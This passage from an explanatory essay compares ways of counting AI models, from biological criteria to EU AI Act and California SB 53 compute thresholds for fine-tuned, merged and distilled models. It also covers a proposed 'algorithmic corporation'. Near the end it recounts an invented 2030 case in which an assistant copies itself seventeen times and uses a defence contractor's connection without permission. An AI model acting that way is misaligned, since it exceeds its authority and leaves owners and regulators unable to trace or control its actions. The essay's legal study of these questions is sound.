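It also matters whether the branches were ever owned or used separately. The two parallel midtraining runs of the larger Olmo 3 model were both steps in making a single base model, so it seems natural to say that one model briefly divided and rejoined. When a stranger on Hugging Face merges a hospital's model with a games studio's, the merger looks much more like mating, because the parents have different owners and uses and both remain in use afterwards.

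Clarke's criterion gives a reason to treat the two cases differently. Suppose a company trains two branches separately, averages their weights at the end of every month, and restarts both from the average. If one branch gains a useful change of 0.08 in some weight and the other has no change there, both begin the next month with a change of 0.04. Neither branch can keep an advantage over the other, much as neither of two aspen stems can if their roots share sugar equally. Regular merging therefore holds the branches together as one individual. An occasional merger between models that otherwise compete does not unite them, and it adds a new competitor.

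Merging also makes descent harder to record. A merged model can have three parents, as with Gilestro's specialists, or eight, as with the image models that Horoi and colleagues combined, so a family tree that records only one parent per model will omit most of its ancestry. Some botanists count a seedling as half an offspring for each parent, and a similar rule could credit the parents of a 70/30 merger with 0.7 and 0.3 of an offspring. That might be adequate for comparing how successful the parents have been, but it would be a bad guide to safety, because a parent that supplied 30 per cent of the mixture may still have passed on a serious fault.

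## How EU and California law count a model that is trained further

Regulators also need to count models, because when a fault inherited from a parent model does damage, they have to work out which company should have caught it. A company that makes a model more dangerous may have no duty to test it if regulators don't count the result as a new model. But if they count too many modified models as new, a small firm that spends an afternoon fine-tuning may face the same paperwork as the laboratory that trained the base model.

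The European Union's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as serious harm to public health or security, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 also places duties on developers of the very largest models.

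Both laws rely on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's rough threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³ operations, if the model can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵, EU law presumes that the model carries systemic risk. California's threshold is 10²⁶.

### The provider's own training

The *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the AI Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

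The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pretraining run, the main run that builds its general abilities. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models". The Commission chose a broad meaning of "model" because developers distil, compress and merge models so much that it is hard to say where one ends and another begins.

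This rule is close to Harper's way of counting plants. Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 Think would probably be one model under it, although they are two by Godfrey-Smith's definition.

The rule stops a provider from resetting the count. Suppose a company releases a model after 9 × 10²⁴ operations and later trains it with another 2 × 10²⁴. The total passes the threshold of 10²⁵, and the company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the total will pass it. If every round of training produced a new model with its own count, the company could keep training for years without reaching the threshold.

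Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline covers a model's whole lifecycle, so a provider that keeps training an old model keeps the later date. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that another company that significantly changes such a model after August 2025 does seem to fall under the rules for the version it has modified. The firm also notes that the Commission seems to avoid calling that version a new model.

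### Another company's training

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third as much computing power as the original training.

The threshold is a fraction because the same amount of new text takes more computing to learn in a larger model. For many language models, the Commission estimates training compute as

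C ≈ 6PD,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Training the whole model on a further D′ tokens takes about 6PD′, so the ratio of the two is D′/D. In practice, then, the test is whether the second company used more than a third as much text as the first, whatever the size of the model.

If the second company cannot be expected to know how much computing the original took, and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original carries systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it does not.

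These figures are usually much stricter than the ordinary rule. If training the base model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a company that knows this can use up to 2 × 10²⁴ to train it further without becoming a provider. A company that doesn't know and can't estimate the figure has a limit sixty times lower, so it has a good reason to ask the base model's developer.

A company that becomes a provider has to document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company takes on the extra duties for such models. The modified model inherits this status even if the modification made it safer, unless the company persuades the Commission otherwise.

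In July 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications would reach the threshold. Cursor's later training of Kimi K2.5 probably reached it, since Cursor estimated that this used about three times as much computing as training the base model, or nine times the threshold.

The Commission can amend the guidelines, and it changed one figure before publishing them. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the consultation draft suggested 10²² operations as the threshold for a general-purpose model, a tenth of the final number. The final number seems not to have changed since. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives 10²³ in July 2026, although it dates the guidelines to that year. There is more pressure to change the systemic-risk threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably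 pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Enforcement has begun. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### California's running total

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, defines a *frontier model* as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative.

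A *frontier developer* is someone who has trained, or started to train, such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing on it. This means checking both the model's total and the developer's own.

California requires frontier developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report is the same in both cases, so nobody has to decide whether a heavily modified model is new, only which modifications are substantial. The legislature left much of that decision to the companies. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide this.

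SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning instead. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created another covered model, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. For a base model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, that threshold is 15 per cent of the original compute, less than half the share that the EU's test requires.

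SB 53's definitions may change as well. California's Department of Technology must review them every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them and whether outsiders can check this.

### The same training under both laws

Suppose a company called Alder trains a base model with 500 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, this takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An unrelated company, Birch, trains a copy on another 3 trillion tokens, which takes 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, or 30 per cent of Alder's total. Under the EU's test, Birch is not a provider. If Birch uses about 3.7 trillion tokens instead, its training takes 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 37 per cent of Alder's total, and it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. Neither version comes close to California's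 threshold.

Alder also has a larger model, which it trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and now trains with another 3 × 10²⁵. Under EU law it is still the same model, but Alder must update its documents and reassess its risks. California law adds the two amounts, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the model a frontier model and Alder a frontier developer.

| Who trains, and how much | EU | California |
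|---|---|---|
| Birch adds 0.9 × 10²⁵ to Alder's 3 × 10²⁵ | Birch is not a provider | Total 3.9 × 10²⁵, below the threshold |
| Birch adds 1.1 × 10²⁵ to Alder's 3 × 10²⁵ | Birch becomes a provider | Total 4.1 × 10²⁵, below the threshold |
| Alder adds 1.1 × 10²⁵ to its own 3 × 10²⁵ | Same model, same provider | Total 4.1 × 10²⁵, below the threshold |
| Alder adds 3 × 10²⁵ to its own 8 × 10²⁵ | Same model, same provider | Total 1.1 × 10²⁶; Alder is a frontier developer |
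| Birch adds 3 × 10²⁵ to Alder's 8 × 10²⁵ | Birch becomes a provider | Total 1.1 × 10²⁶, but neither company used that much |

On the most natural reading of California's law, the finished model in the last row is a frontier model, because the total includes the original run. But Alder used 8 × 10²⁵ operations and Birch 3 × 10²⁵, so neither is a frontier developer, and the duties apply to nobody. A court might read the definitions differently.

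The EU results near the threshold can also change with what a company knows and how accurately it estimates compute. If Birch had no way to know or estimate Alder's figure, its limit would be 3.3 × 10²⁴, and even the smaller modification would make it a provider. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a company that reported 0.9 × 10²⁵ in good faith might have used 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

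### Why it matters who does the training

The second and third rows of the table describe the same amount of training on the same base. If Alder and Birch also used the same data and settings, they could end up with identical weights. Yet in the EU, Birch becomes a second provider with its own duties, while Alder's training counts as part of its existing model's lifecycle. If Alder had hired Birch to do the work, there would still be one model with one provider.

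None of the biological criteria works like this. A botanist doesn't count a runner differently because a neighbour planted it, though ownership can matter indirectly on Clarke's view.

The distinction makes sense as a rule about responsibility, though. The Commission argues that Alder can't reasonably foresee how a large modification by another company will change the systemic risk. If Birch makes the modification, it can foresee the change, or is at least better placed to find out. When Alder modifies its own model, it must already keep assessing the risk, so naming a second provider would add nothing.

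It is less clear who has done the training when a customer fine-tunes a model through the original company's servers. The customer chooses the data, but the company holds the weights and may never share them. The Commission says each case needs its own assessment and control of the weights may be an important factor. A hospital that downloads a model and trains it on its own records might therefore count as a modifier, while one that sends the same records to the provider's servers for training might not.

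### What the operations leave out

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. For example, it does not consider a model that can only transcribe speech to be general-purpose, even if the model was trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the first threshold.

Compute is probably a worse proxy for how much a modification changes a model. An outside company could have given Olmo 3 its ability to handle long documents without coming near the one-third threshold, since that stage took only about 2 per cent of the base model's GPU time. Fine-tuning on a little malicious code would also stay far below the threshold, yet it can make a model misbehave well beyond coding. The underlying test is whether the change is significant, so the Commission could still treat such a company as a provider. A company that checked only how much compute it had used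 would think it wasn't one.

Several modest modifications can also add up to a large one. Suppose Birch adds 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations to Alder's base of 3 × 10²⁵, and then two more companies in turn add the same amount each to the version they receive. The last version has had 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations of further training, almost as much as the original training. Each company used less than a third of the original amount, and the rule doesn't add their shares together.

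For the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission does add up computing from different sources, so a developer who merges models or starts from existing weights must include the computing that produced those weights. For example, if a base model is trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and two branches each add 1.5 × 10²⁴, each branch totals 9.5 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. Merging the branches takes hardly any computing, but it brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold even with the shared base counted only once.

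If one provider made both branches and never merged them, the total depends on whether they count as one model or two. Each branch is under the threshold on its own, but if they are one model, as the lifecycle rule suggests, their combined training may exceed it. The guidelines don't address this case directly. Botanists face the same choice when they decide whether to count ramets or genets, but here it could determine whether a company has to assess systemic risk.

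When a student model is trained by distillation, its total leaves out the computing used to train its teacher, but includes the computing used to generate the teacher's answers unless these are publicly available. Suppose a teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If generating its answers takes 1 × 10²⁴ and training the student on them takes 4 × 10²⁴, the student's total is 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold, however much it has learned from its teacher. The Commission applies this rule even when the teacher and student are the same model, so the law can treat a model as its own parent.

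### Identifying agents that copy, split and merge

Neither law does much to settle which running copy did something. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, begins with an invented case set in 2030. Someone lets an assistant, Claude, improve a slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult a service based on another company's model and work with a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the version of Claude that approved this. The eighteen Claudes might be one agent, since they began as identical copies, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

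Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two purposes a count might serve. *Thin* identification connects each action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must identify their customers. It doesn't require a theory of where one AI ends and another begins, as long as it traces each action to the right person. *Thick* identification sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals.

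They want the second as well because a careful owner may be unable to predict or monitor everything an agent does. They compare this with a murder by a Wal-Mart employee. The company may rightly be liable if it encouraged the crime or ignored warnings, but the law must also be able to punish the employee, who could most easily have prevented it. A penalty for an AI agent would work the same way only if it fell on the agent that misbehaved and set back that agent's goals. The agent wouldn't need to be conscious for this to work.

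Copying and merging make such agents hard to find. One conversation can move between chips in different countries, and a cluster of copies may have shared goals, competing goals or a mix of both. Arbel and colleagues conclude that no single physical object, model, running instance or conversation reliably marks the boundary of an agent.

Arbel and colleagues propose creating a boundary by law. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would have human owners but AI managers, and it could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits. Each of its official actions would need a secure digital certificate traceable to the owners, which would provide thin identification. For thick identification, Arbel and colleagues rely on economic incentives. Agents need resources such as computing power to pursue their goals, so the managers would have reason to share control only with agents whose goals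 match theirs. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their assets and close.

Two identical copies working for different A-corps would count as parts of two units, and a single A-corp could contain models from three developers. Janzen would count the two copies as parts of one unit and the three developers' models as parts of separate units. The proposal is closer to Clarke's view, since audits and limited permissions would restrain competition inside an A-corp. If an A-corp made a hundred copies of its manager or merged two of them, it would still be one A-corp with one set of assets to lose.

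Whether penalties can deter an A-corp depends largely on whether the AI system managing it has stable goals. Further training could change those goals while the A-corp kept its name, certificate and debts. A human corporation also survives a change of directors, and people it has harmed can still collect damages, but a fine can't deter a manager whose goals no longer include keeping the corporation's assets.

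The A-corp would also be the wrong unit for repairing a fault in the weights. Suppose ten thousand A-corps use copies of one checkpoint, and one of them causes an accident because of a flaw in its weights. Closing that A-corp would leave the flaw in the other 9,999. To remove the flaw everywhere, a regulator would need to know which other A-corps run those weights and which models developers have since trained from them.
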